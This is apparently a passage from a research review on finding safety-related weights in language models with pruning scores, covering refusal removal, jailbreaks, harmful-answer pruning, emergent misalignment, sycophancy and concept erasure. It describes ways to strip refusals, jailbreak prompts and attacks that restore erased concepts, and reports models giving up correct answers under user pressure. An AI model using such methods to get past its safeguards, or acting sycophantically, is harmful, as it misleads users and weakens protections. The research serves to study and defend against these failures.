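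Some variation between selections is unavoidable because each score is an estimate from 128 examples and the cut-off is sharp, so small errors move many weights in or out. Changing the source of the requests seems to matter more than drawing a new sample from the same source. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between SafeNeuron's selections on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after subtracting utility, as they added data sets one by one. The last data set reduced the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from the other source.

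Subtracting utility weights has a more worrying effect. On Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the top 1% of weights for utility from the top 1% for safety lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.20 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.31 for Wanda. The overlap can fall only if the subtraction removes a larger fraction of the shared weights than of the other selected weights, so the weights that the scores select most consistently are also the most likely to serve ordinary tasks.

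Suppose each of the ten selections has 100 weights, 80 common to all ten and 20 found in no other. The IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. If half of the common weights also serve utility and none of the others do, subtracting the utility weights leaves 40 common weights out of 240, and the IoU falls to 0.17. This is close to some of the measured values for SNIP, although two thirds of each remaining selection would still be common to all ten. Agreement after subtraction is well above chance, but the evidence for a stable region that serves only safety is much weaker than for a stable region in general.

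### Why Wanda is more stable than SNIP

A score can select the same weights each time even if they are unrelated to safety. Magnitude pruning, for example, would select the same weights for all ten safety sets, giving an IoU of 1. Wanda's score also uses weight magnitudes, and only its input norms change with the text.

Suppose two weights in a row have equally strong inputs, and one weight is five times as large as the other. New text can reverse their order in Wanda's ranking only if the smaller weight's input becomes more than five times as strong as the larger weight's. Inputs that are strong on almost any text make the ranking even more stable. SNIP also uses the weight's size, but multiplies it by a gradient estimated separately for each weight, so its ranking changes more from sample to sample.

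Wanda's higher overlap does not mean that it locates safety behaviour better. In the noise test, SNIP's selections had a larger effect than Wanda's on all eight models at 1%, although SNIP was much less stable in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Comparing the overlap with chance is too lenient for the same reason. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between a safety selection and one based on, say, cooking questions and their answers. If two safety selections overlap no more than that, their agreement reflects general properties of the model. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison. The large drop after subtracting utility weights suggests this baseline would be far above 0.5%.

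### Requests about similar subjects select similar weights

Li and colleagues also built five safety sets, one each on cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. They measured how similar in meaning the requests in each pair of sets were, using their average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They then compared this similarity with the overlap between the selected weights.

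On the two Llama-2 models, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.68 for SNIP and 0.74 to 0.77 for Wanda. These figures come from only ten pairs. For SNIP on the 7B model, the p-values were between 0.10 and 0.13, so the correlation there could be due to chance. The other p-values were 0.03 or lower, but they overstate the evidence somewhat because the pairs are not independent. Each safety set appears in four of the ten.

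The refusals are nearly the same for every subject, and Wanda's norms cover only the reply, so the subject can affect the norms only through what attention carries over from the request. Part of the instability may therefore reflect real differences in how the model processes requests. Refusing to help with a drug recipe may depend partly on weights that detect drug-related content, and refusing to help with hacking may depend partly on weights that detect hacking-related content.

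This would make it unrealistic to look for a single region that covers all subjects, but the selected weights could still matter. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may be distributed across the model and depend on the input. They present their findings as evidence of inconsistency, not as a refutation of the effects that earlier studies measured. The most useful next experiment would be to remove the weights selected for one subject and test whether the model still refuses requests about another. If those refusals disappeared too, the differences between the two sets of weights would matter less.

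### Did two sets of refusal weights really barely overlap?

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal weights that B-TAP selects have an overlap of 0.02% with those that Wei and colleagues' method selects. This figure is hard to interpret because Orgad and colleagues don't say which measure of overlap they used, and the choice makes a large difference when one set is about 2,600 times as large as the other.

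If the measure is the Jaccard index, it could not exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained every weight in the smaller one, so a value of 0.02% would be about half the maximum. For example, if B-TAP removes 0.0005% of 8 billion weights, at the lower end of its usual range, the smaller set has 40,000 weights and the larger one has 104 million.

| What 0.02% is a share of | Weights in both sets | Share of the smaller set |
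|---|---|---|
| Both sets combined (Jaccard index) | about 21,000 | 52% |
| The larger set | about 21,000 | 52% |
| The smaller set | 8 | 0.02% |
| For comparison: expected by chance | 520 | 1.3% |

The Jaccard index seems the most likely measure, because Orgad and colleagues use it for the other overlaps between weight sets that they report. If the figure were instead a share of the smaller set, the two sets would overlap only 1/65 as much as random ones. That would be hard to explain, because both methods' scores include the weight's size, which should push the overlap above chance.

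If the 0.02% figure is a Jaccard index, about half of B-TAP's refusal weights also belong to the larger set. The figure would then not be evidence that removing either of two almost entirely different sets of weights can stop refusals. Most of the larger set would still lie outside the smaller one, but only because it is so much larger. Researchers could settle the matter by keeping the shared weights, removing the rest of the larger set and checking whether the model still refuses.

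The two removals affected refusals similarly. Removing the larger set lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85% to 11%, and removing the smaller one lowered it to 6%. Perplexity rose from 6.8 to 8.0 with the larger set removed, but only to 7.0 with the smaller one removed.

Both removals also damaged the models' judgement of what is harmful. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct classified 99% of harmful requests as harmful before pruning, 63% with the smaller set removed, and 18% with the larger set removed. Benchmarks of general ability did not reveal this damage, since average accuracy on the standard reasoning tasks changed by no more than two points. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, the model without the larger set responded that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Because these removals damaged an ability other than refusing, they fail Li and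 colleagues' locality requirement.

### Looking for directions instead of weights

Looking at weights one at a time might make safety and utility seem entangled. Safety could be spread over many weights and still form a distinct pattern, such as a direction that combines many of a layer's individual outputs. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such patterns in the changes that alignment training makes to a model.

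They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model and broke each matrix of differences into directions, ordered by how much of the change each one accounts for. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, then

$$P_k = U_k U_k^\top$$

keeps the part of any later change to the weights that lies in those directions, and $I - P_k$ removes it. They repeated the analysis with models that they had trained only on safe replies, to separate safety from the other effects of alignment.

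Next, they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have changed the weights in those directions more than mathematics training did. But the share of the weight change in those directions was about the same for both. For either kind of training, keeping only the change in the top directions preserved more of the training's effect than keeping an equally large part of the change in random directions. The top directions therefore strongly influence behaviour in general.

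When the group trained on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% mathematics, it also could not remove the harmful effect while preserving the useful one, however many directions it kept. For Qwen-2.5-3B, keeping 1% of the directions gave a mathematics accuracy of 0.63 and a harmfulness score of 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping 99% gave 0.69 and 1.83.

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of the weight changes from alignment, harmful training and mathematics training. The directions from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence against a separate safety subspace, since alignment and harmful training both affect safety, in opposite ways. But the harmful and mathematics training runs started from the same aligned model, while alignment started from the base model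 and used a different training process. This could produce some of the similarity between the two fine-tuning runs, whatever the data.

The group found no separation in activations either. The activation patterns from two collections of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than those from a harmful collection and a set of mathematics problems.

These results fit the drop in overlap that Li and colleagues found after subtracting utility weights, but they don't rule out safety-critical weights. A few weights scattered across every row affect all of a layer's outputs, so they need not correspond to a small number of output directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also ranked directions by how much of the weight change during alignment each one explains, so their tests could easily miss a direction that matters for refusals but explains little of that change. Wei and colleagues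 instead used ActSVD to choose directions by their importance for refusals, and removing those directions stopped most refusals.

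## Which other behaviours have been traced to weights with these scores?

When a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safety training) defeats a chat model's refusal, the model still has to write the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues designed B-TAP to find the weights that writing such answers depends on, and then applied it to a second failure, emergent misalignment. A later study used it on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

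### What the sign of the score means

For each weight, B-TAP averages the product of the weight and its gradient over a set of prompts and replies:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The loss $L(x)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the reply, as in Wei and colleagues' version of SNIP, but B-TAP keeps the score's sign instead of taking an absolute value. Removing the weight changes the loss by about $-I_{ij}$, so if the score is negative, removal should make the reply less likely. A weight with a negative score therefore supports the reply, and one with a positive score suppresses it.

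Suppose ten weights have scores of the same size, 0.1, and five support a harmful answer while the other five suppress it. The unsigned score ranks all ten equally, and removing them all does not change the loss on that answer, to first order. Removing only the five supporting weights raises the loss by 0.5, which makes the answer about 40% less likely.

Because the average keeps the sign, a weight that supports some replies and suppresses others scores close to zero. This cancellation ruined the ranking when Das and colleagues tried signed averages for compression on ordinary text, but it helps B-TAP, which looks for weights that support harmful answers in general. B-TAP also needs a large average gradient, which it gets from answers that the intact model would rarely give. Orgad and colleagues produced such answers by disabling refusals in a copy of each model and having it answer 412 harmful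 requests from AdvBench.

B-TAP also computes unsigned SNIP scores on ordinary instructions and keeps the highest-scoring weights to protect ordinary abilities. It ignores the sign here because a large effect in either direction would change behaviour that should stay the same. Orgad and colleagues add that the sign is more sensitive to noise and harder to interpret on such text. In their tests, using signed scores for removal and unsigned scores for protection gave the best results.

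For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers took the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers as candidates and protected the top 0.07% for ordinary tasks. They removed at most about 0.001% of the model's weights, so the protection step must have excluded roughly three quarters of the candidates because they also ranked high for ordinary tasks.

### Harmful answers after pruning

Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers from three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. They measured this with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores a refusal or a harmless reply as 0 and a full answer with specific, relevant help as 1. They tested eight kinds of jailbreak. On the five they treated as additional checks, the average score fell by 32% to 99.5%, depending on the attack and the model.

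The hardest test combined a jailbreak with the removal of refusal weights, so that the pruned model could not fall back on refusing. On requests from outside AdvBench, the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5-14B and 32B models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On AdvBench requests that the researchers had set aside, pruning could cut the Llama model's score by 82% while lowering factual accuracy by no more than five points. Some of the selected weights may be specific to AdvBench, since the Llama model's score fell by only about half on the other requests, but the two tests also used different versions of the jailbreak.

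Removing random weights matched for size and matrix changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This is a weak control, though, because removing almost any 50,000 weights from a model this large has no visible effect.

The weights selected for harmful answers are also more spread out than those for refusals. Orgad and colleagues could disrupt refusals by pruning five to seven consecutive blocks, but for harmful answers in the Llama model, they had to prune 16 of the 32 blocks to match the full effect. The best run of eight blocks left the score at 0.61. In the two Qwen models, no run of half the blocks was enough.

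### Do different harms share weights?

Orgad and colleagues next scored weights on one type of harm and tested the pruned model on another. They removed requests that belonged to both types, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the two types were malware and privacy violations. Pruning weights selected on malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the effect transferred strongly between almost every pair of harm types.

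The weights selected for two harmful categories had a much higher Jaccard index with each other than either set had with the weights selected for answering trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which removes the weights that rank high on ordinary instructions from each selection. Those are the weights that harmful answers and trivia would be most likely to share.

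Transfer between harms is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but it does not show what the mechanism does. The weights might help produce harmful content, or they might help the model go ahead with any request that resembles those it has learned to refuse. If the second explanation is right, pruning them should also interfere with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and it did when the researchers asked for legitimate financial advice. The Llama model refused 2.3% of these requests before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14B model began 73% of its answers with an apology after pruning and none before.

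### General ability and the recognition of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether removing the weights for writing harmful answers also damaged a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, judge whether a request is harmful, or explain why it is.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
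| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Mean accuracy on reasoning tasks | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |

The pruned models could still recognise most harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so producing harm and understanding it depend on partly different weights. Orgad and colleagues describe the other abilities as "largely intact". That is fair for the detection of harmful requests, but it understates two problems: after pruning, a Llama model called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, and the quality of Qwen's explanations dropped by more than a point. The researchers also had to bypass refusals to measure these abilities, because the pruned models otherwise refused in 99%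 to 100% of cases to explain why a request was harmful.

The largest loss of general ability is in following instructions. This probably comes from the extra refusals, since some of the removed weights seem to suppress refusals in the intact model.

Orgad and colleagues then ran B-TAP on each of the other abilities. The selected sets of weights overlapped little, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. In the Qwen model, the researchers could remove the ability to detect harm and leave the others mostly intact. They could not do this in the Llama model, where detection, trivia accuracy and coherent writing all declined together as they pruned more weights.

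### Can B-TAP isolate any ability?

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to factual knowledge, to test whether it could remove any ability cleanly. If it could, its success with harmful answers would be weak evidence of how models organise harm. The researchers scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions, removed the weights that supported the answers, and measured trivia accuracy and harmfulness under a jailbreak.

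Pruning for harmful answers had greatly reduced harmfulness with little loss of factual knowledge. Pruning for facts reduced harmfulness and factual knowledge in rough proportion in all three models. The researchers conclude that only some abilities are separable, and that giving harmful answers is one of them but factual knowledge is not.

The result shows that the method fails on some targets, but harmfulness scores are an imperfect measure of its side effects. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers with specific, relevant information, which a model that has lost facts can't supply. Losing facts would therefore lower the scores somewhat, even if factual recall and harmful answering used separate weights. B-TAP also protects weights used for factual recall, because many ordinary instructions call for facts. Testing the fact-pruned models on grammar or arithmetic would show more clearly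 whether factual knowledge shares weights with other abilities.

### Separability and training stages in OLMo 3

Orgad and colleagues suspected that safety training concentrates harmful answers in a few separable weights, an effect they call mechanistic compression. Pruning usually gave a better trade-off between harmfulness and accuracy in aligned models than in the same models before alignment. Under one jailbreak, with a loss of at most five points of trivia accuracy, pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 48% in the version trained only to predict text.

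They looked more closely at OLMo 3, a 7B model with public checkpoints from each stage of its training. The table shows how much pruning could reduce harmfulness while lowering trivia accuracy by at most ten points. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies, and preference optimization trains it to favour the better of two replies.

| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Reduction, refusals working | Reduction, refusals disabled |
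|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | not tested |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The improvement looks gradual when refusals are working, but much of it comes from pruning making a model that has learned to refuse do so more often. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and disabling refusals cut the benefit of pruning by more than half. After preference optimization, disabling refusals hardly changed the benefit, so by then pruning was impairing the harmful answers themselves.

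Ten points is a large allowance for a model that answers only about 45% of the trivia questions correctly. With a five-point limit, the reductions with refusals disabled were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8% for the last three stages, so the reduction still jumps at preference optimization.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, behaved like the earlier OLMo stage, with a reduction of 39.7% at the ten-point limit. This supports the idea that following instructions is not enough. But each OLMo checkpoint has also had more training of every kind than the one before it, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. They also found harmful answers easier to separate from general ability in larger models. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tried, with 1.5 billion weights, they could not separate the two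 at all.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice may suggest illegal street racing to a bored user.

Orgad and colleagues asked whether this spread depends on particular weights that they could remove in advance. They used three collections of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, and proceeded as follows:

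1. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one collection.
2. They had the fine-tuned model answer another 1,000 prompts from the same collection.
3. They computed signed SNIP scores for those answers on the original model, which had not seen any bad advice.
4. They removed the selected weights from the original model and then fine-tuned it on the 5,000 examples.

The test used eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge model rated it misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. Pruning lowered the rate of such answers for every model and collection. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B model told a bored user to daydream about big changes in life.

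After fine-tuning, pruned models gave bad advice on the narrow subject almost as much as unpruned models, even on the prompts the researchers had used to select the weights, so pruning did not work by stopping the model from learning. Random pruning did not reduce the spread to other subjects, and removing the weights for harmful answers reduced it only occasionally. Complying with harmful requests and generalising from bad advice therefore seem to be different problems, although both are called misalignment.

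The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the lowest rate after fine-tuning on the same subject, which makes the results for that subject look better than they should. Transfer between subjects is better evidence. In most cases, pruning weights selected on one kind of bad advice also limited the spread from another, and these selections overlapped more with each other than with weights selected for trivia. Pruning sometimes reduced general ability. For example, coding ability dropped clearly when the researchers pruned the weights selected on extreme sports advice from Qwen2.5-14B.

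It isn't clear why removing the weights beforehand works so well. Fine-tuning could in principle produce the same general tendency using other weights, as it seems to do when it restores behaviours that pruning has removed. Perhaps 5,000 narrow examples create little pressure to do so, since the model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming worse at anything else.

### Sycophancy and warranted updating

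*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies models that give up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Many researchers explain this factual sycophancy as approval-seeking, which training on human ratings rewards. Shapira and colleagues suspected that it comes from a more general behaviour, the revising of answers in response to new information, which a useful model has to do. A user's mistaken belief is also new information, though poorly supported.

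Tests on commercial models fitted this idea. Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist those from better sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. System prompts that warned only against agreeing with the user made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source.

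Shapira and colleagues used a variant of B-TAP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find out whether the two behaviours share weights. For each model, they collected 512 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. They scored each weight by how much its removal should reduce the probability of the wrong answer. Their formula has an extra minus sign, so a positive score means the weight supports the wrong answer, the reverse of the original convention. They protected weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, ranked the rest within each matrix, and removed the top 1,000 across the model, or about one weight in every seven million.

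On new questions with the same wording of the user's claim, this small change reduced the rate at which the Llama model gave in from 57.4% to 37.5%, and the Qwen model's rate from 51.3% to 29.4%. Matched random pruning left the rates at 57.4% and 50.8%. The reduction also held on an unused collection of questions and for new forms of pressure. When the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, the Llama model's rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%.

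Shapira and colleagues then tested the pruned models on claims from professors, textbooks and other sources that the prompt described as reliable. They had not used such claims to choose which weights to prune. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each claim moved the model toward the answer it suggested. A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17.

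| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

Pruning to reduce sycophancy also made the models less willing to accept good corrections. In the Llama model, the influence of a reliable source with the right answer fell by 53%, while the intended drop, in the influence of a user with a wrong answer, was only 35%. In the Qwen model, the drops were 25% and 42%, respectively.

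The pruned models could still learn from a prompt in other ways. When the researchers replaced the category names in a classification task with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the models learned the labels from examples about as well as before pruning. The damage was therefore not a general loss of attention to the prompt.

It may also be narrower than the weighing of evidence. In the Llama model, pruning reduced the influence of suggestions far more than that of doubts, whoever expressed them. A suggestion names an option for the model to choose, so the removed weights might partly help to copy a named option into the answer. The Qwen results fit this explanation less well, because doubts lost about as much influence as suggestions in that model.

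### When a label doesn't match a mechanism

Shapira and colleagues also selected 1,000 weights by scoring them only on claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, and compared these weights with the ones selected for sycophancy.

| Compared with the sycophancy weights | Llama, shared weights | Qwen, shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Updating on reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
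| Recalling facts for trivia questions | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The first row gives a realistic maximum, because even two selections for the same behaviour differ when the examples change. The overlap with warranted updating is a little under half of that maximum. The last row shows that the overlap doesn't come simply from recalling facts, but this control is incomplete because the trivia questions had open answers, while the other two tasks were multiple choice. Some shared weights might just help the model choose an option letter, although the researchers protected weights that mattered for neutral multiple-choice questions. The pruning experiment doesn't have this weakness, and it also suggests a shared mechanism.

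People distinguish sycophancy from accepting a correction by whether the model should have changed its answer, which depends on how well supported the claim in the prompt is. A weight that makes the answer follow claims in the prompt will contribute to both behaviours, and no ranking of weights can separate that weight's effect when the claim is well supported from its effect when the claim is poorly supported.

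The label "sycophancy" can also be too broad, since it usually includes excessive praise for a user's work and excessive support for a user's personal decisions. Removing the 1,000 weights selected for one kind of sycophancy had no consistent effect on either, though it did affect a useful behaviour that isn't called sycophancy. On average, the Llama model's feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems was as positive as before, and the Qwen model's became slightly more positive.

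Standard benchmarks would have missed this, because the pruned models' scores on reading, knowledge and coding stayed close to the originals. A study that used only those benchmarks would have reported a small set of weights specific to sycophancy. Weights that researchers have labelled as serving refusal or safety could also have other effects that benchmarks missed. A natural next step for sycophancy would be to add warranted corrections to the protected examples and measure how much pruning still reduces sycophancy. The reduction might still be large, since about two thirds of the selected weights fall outside the shared group.

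### Erasing concepts from image generators

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) uses Wanda to remove unwanted content from the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image matching the prompt appears. To erase Van Gogh's style, the researchers ran pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and computed Wanda scores for both prompts in each pair in one of the two linear layers of each feed-forward network.

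They removed a weight if it ranked near the top of its row for the style prompts and also had a higher score there than for the plain prompts. The size of the weight is the same in both scores, so for any nonzero weight the comparison reduces to the inputs:

$$|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X^{\text{style}}_j \rVert_2 > |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X^{\text{plain}}_j \rVert_2 \iff \lVert X^{\text{style}}_j \rVert_2 > \lVert X^{\text{plain}}_j \rVert_2$$

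The second condition therefore selects inputs that are stronger when the style is present, and only the ranking within rows determines which of their weights are selected. The researchers repeated this for each of the early steps, usually the first ten of 50, and removed every weight that qualified at any of those steps, about 0.12% of the model.

The clearest result is for nudity. On 4,703 prompts known for producing inappropriate images, the original model generated nudity for 796 and the pruned model for 47. That is a 94% reduction, compared with 88% for the best competing method. When attackers optimised prompts against the pruned model itself, 64.8% of attempts still succeeded, a lower rate than for the other methods. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed a few related breeds, much as pruning for harmful answers affected harmless financial advice.

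*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compared ConceptPrune with newer methods and found ConceptPrune the hardest to defeat with adversarial prompts. The paper's own method came second but preserved unrelated concepts better than ConceptPrune. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

### Feature circuits in vision networks

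Researchers used SNIP to explain individual parts of a network before anyone applied it to refusals. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) looked for the earlier weights that a single feature of an image classifier depends on. They replaced the loss in SNIP's formula with the activation of that feature, then averaged the scores within each kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one channel of a convolutional layer to one channel of the next.

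In a test that runs opposite to the safety experiments, Hamblin and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring kernels and checked whether the feature still responded to 2,000 images as it had in the full network. A match shows that the kept kernels are enough to reproduce the feature, a stronger claim than that the feature needs them. Across several networks, SNIP preserved features better than magnitude pruning and about as well as two related gradient scores.

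Their detailed examples use one of those related scores, the product of an activation and its gradient. One feature in AlexNet had 12,864 kernels leading into it, and a circuit of just 13 closely reproduced its responses. Another feature responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. They scored kernels separately on each group of images and found two circuits that shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. This feature therefore had more than one mechanism, as sycophancy seems to.

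Later work has moved from vision to language and added stricter checks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into components and prunes those that a particular prediction doesn't need. The procedure includes an adversarial search for removals that break the prediction. Without this search, it labels many important components unimportant, and the resulting circuit looks simpler than the real computation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) alternates pruning with retraining to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Choosing the connections at random instead of by an attribution score gave circuits that were typically 50 times larger.

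### Unlearning by pruning

*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) applied selective pruning to unlearning. If a few weights held a piece of knowledge, removing them would make a model forget it with little compute. The B-TAP experiments suggest caution about this approach, because they did not cleanly isolate the weights for factual recall, and the weights for harmful answers supported producing those answers more than the knowledge behind them.

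Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on only 30 harmful examples, which restored much of the models' ability to give harmful answers. This would be hard to explain if pruning had erased the underlying knowledge. However, a judge model rated the new answers less useful than those of unpruned models after the same fine-tuning, and some had the layout of a harmful answer but no working content.

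In image generators, recovery may not need new examples of the removed concept. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports an attack that uses the positions of the pruned weights, which anyone who receives the model can find because those weights are set to zero. The attack was tested on models pruned of the weights that two gradient-based methods had linked to particular objects. It raised recognition of the erased objects from 21% to 66% for one method and 68% for the other.

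## Can the scores be used to protect or restore safety?

Even an imperfect list of safety-critical weights could be useful. Engineers could spare the listed weights when compressing a model, freeze them during fine-tuning, or repair them afterwards. Researchers have tried all three, and have also used the scores to remove weights that support harmful answers.

### Does ordinary compression weaken refusals?

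Wanda preserves each layer's outputs on general text, but its score does not specifically protect refusals. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), earlier benchmark studies found that pruned models lose some of their safety, while quantized models lose almost none.

Light pruning may make some chat models refuse harmful requests more often. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% and 30% of the attention weights in three chat models with 7 billion weights each. The paper tested them with 225 harmful tasks inserted into ten jailbreak prompts, such as one that told the model to play an internet user with no morals. Llama-2-chat refused more often with 10% or 20% of these weights removed, with an average gain of 8.5%, but at 30% it refused less often than before pruning.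 Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, the least safe of the three at the start, hardly changed.

Pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 7% of the weights in Llama-2's linear layers. Pruning the MLP layers, or all layers equally, helped less. The gain is unlikely to come from the pruned models producing gibberish, because the judge model counted irrelevant and incorrect answers as successful jailbreaks, so such answers would have made the models look less safe.

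Two further tests add little evidence that pruning protects against jailbreaks. When Hasan and colleagues put AdvBench requests into the same jailbreak prompts, Llama-2-chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. They also tested each model on ten requests with an algorithm that optimises an adversarial suffix. It succeeded four times on the original model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but an exact test on so few cases gives about 0.09, and this was one of four comparisons.

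Hasan and colleagues attribute the effect to regularization, meaning that pruning removes fine detail the model had fitted too closely. At 20% sparsity, the words of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding role play, and the model assigned the jailbreak text a lower probability. Another possibility is that pruning slightly damages the model, making it worse at following elaborate instructions, including those in a jailbreak. Hasan and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because the benchmark scores held up, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% sparsity and to 15.5% at 30%. The other benchmarks don't test whether a model can follow a long and unusual instruction.

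The benefit did not appear in a model that reads both images and text. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates coherent refusals from incoherent output. With Wanda, coherent refusals of harmful requests fell from 37.0% at 10% sparsity to 35.6% at 20% and 31.7% at 30%, and safety dropped sharply somewhere between 30% and 50%. Pruning 30 components that looked safety-critical at 50% sparsity left a refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% for random components. Anyone who compresses a chat model with Wanda therefore has to test its refusals directly, because pruning can either improve or weaken safety.

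### Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores

Wei and colleagues also tried pruning to make a model safer, but computed the scores on refusals instead of general text. They removed the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat with the lowest SNIP or Wanda scores and kept only pruned models with a mean accuracy above 0.5. These models resisted attacks slightly better than the original, whereas random pruning made the model less safe. The results for repeated sampling are more reliable than those for adversarial suffixes, because the suffixes came from attacks on the original model and, as Wei and colleagues note, may not work as well on an altered one.

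They conclude that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety, and they take this as support for the scores. But a low score doesn't imply that a weight undermines safety. SNIP ignores the sign of a weight's estimated effect, so weights that work strongly against refusals score high. A score near zero means only that removing the weight should hardly affect the refusals. The small gain in safety could come from millions of tiny effects adding up, or from whatever makes light pruning helpful in the experiments of Hasan and colleagues. Removing the same number of weights, chosen for their low scores on ordinary text, would help to separate these explanations.

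### Compression that spares refusals

If compression can damage refusals, a pruning method could be designed to protect them. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) modifies Probe Pruning, a method that makes a new choice of which input channels to keep for each batch of prompts. Probe Pruning runs a small sample of the batch through a few layers and scores each channel by combining the squared Wanda scores of all its weights.

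The modified method checks for harmful prompts by comparing how the current activity is spread across channels with stored patterns from harmful and harmless prompts. If the current pattern is closer to the harmful one by a set margin, the method first keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It then fills the remaining places by score as usual.

With 30% of the channels removed, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of jailbreak prompts under the modified method, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The protection is partial. At the same pruning level, the model treated 74% of prompts as the unpruned model did, compared with 62% without the protection. The method also depends on detecting harmful prompts, which jailbreaks are designed to disguise, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the check may miss some.

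A channel active on harmful prompts may help produce refusals, or may just process the subject of the request. The paper did not test whether reserving an equal number of other active channels would have helped as much.

### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

Freezing safety-critical weights might keep fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They froze a growing share of the weights, starting with those most important for refusals. The table shows the attack success rate in ordinary use, which was zero before fine-tuning.

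| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
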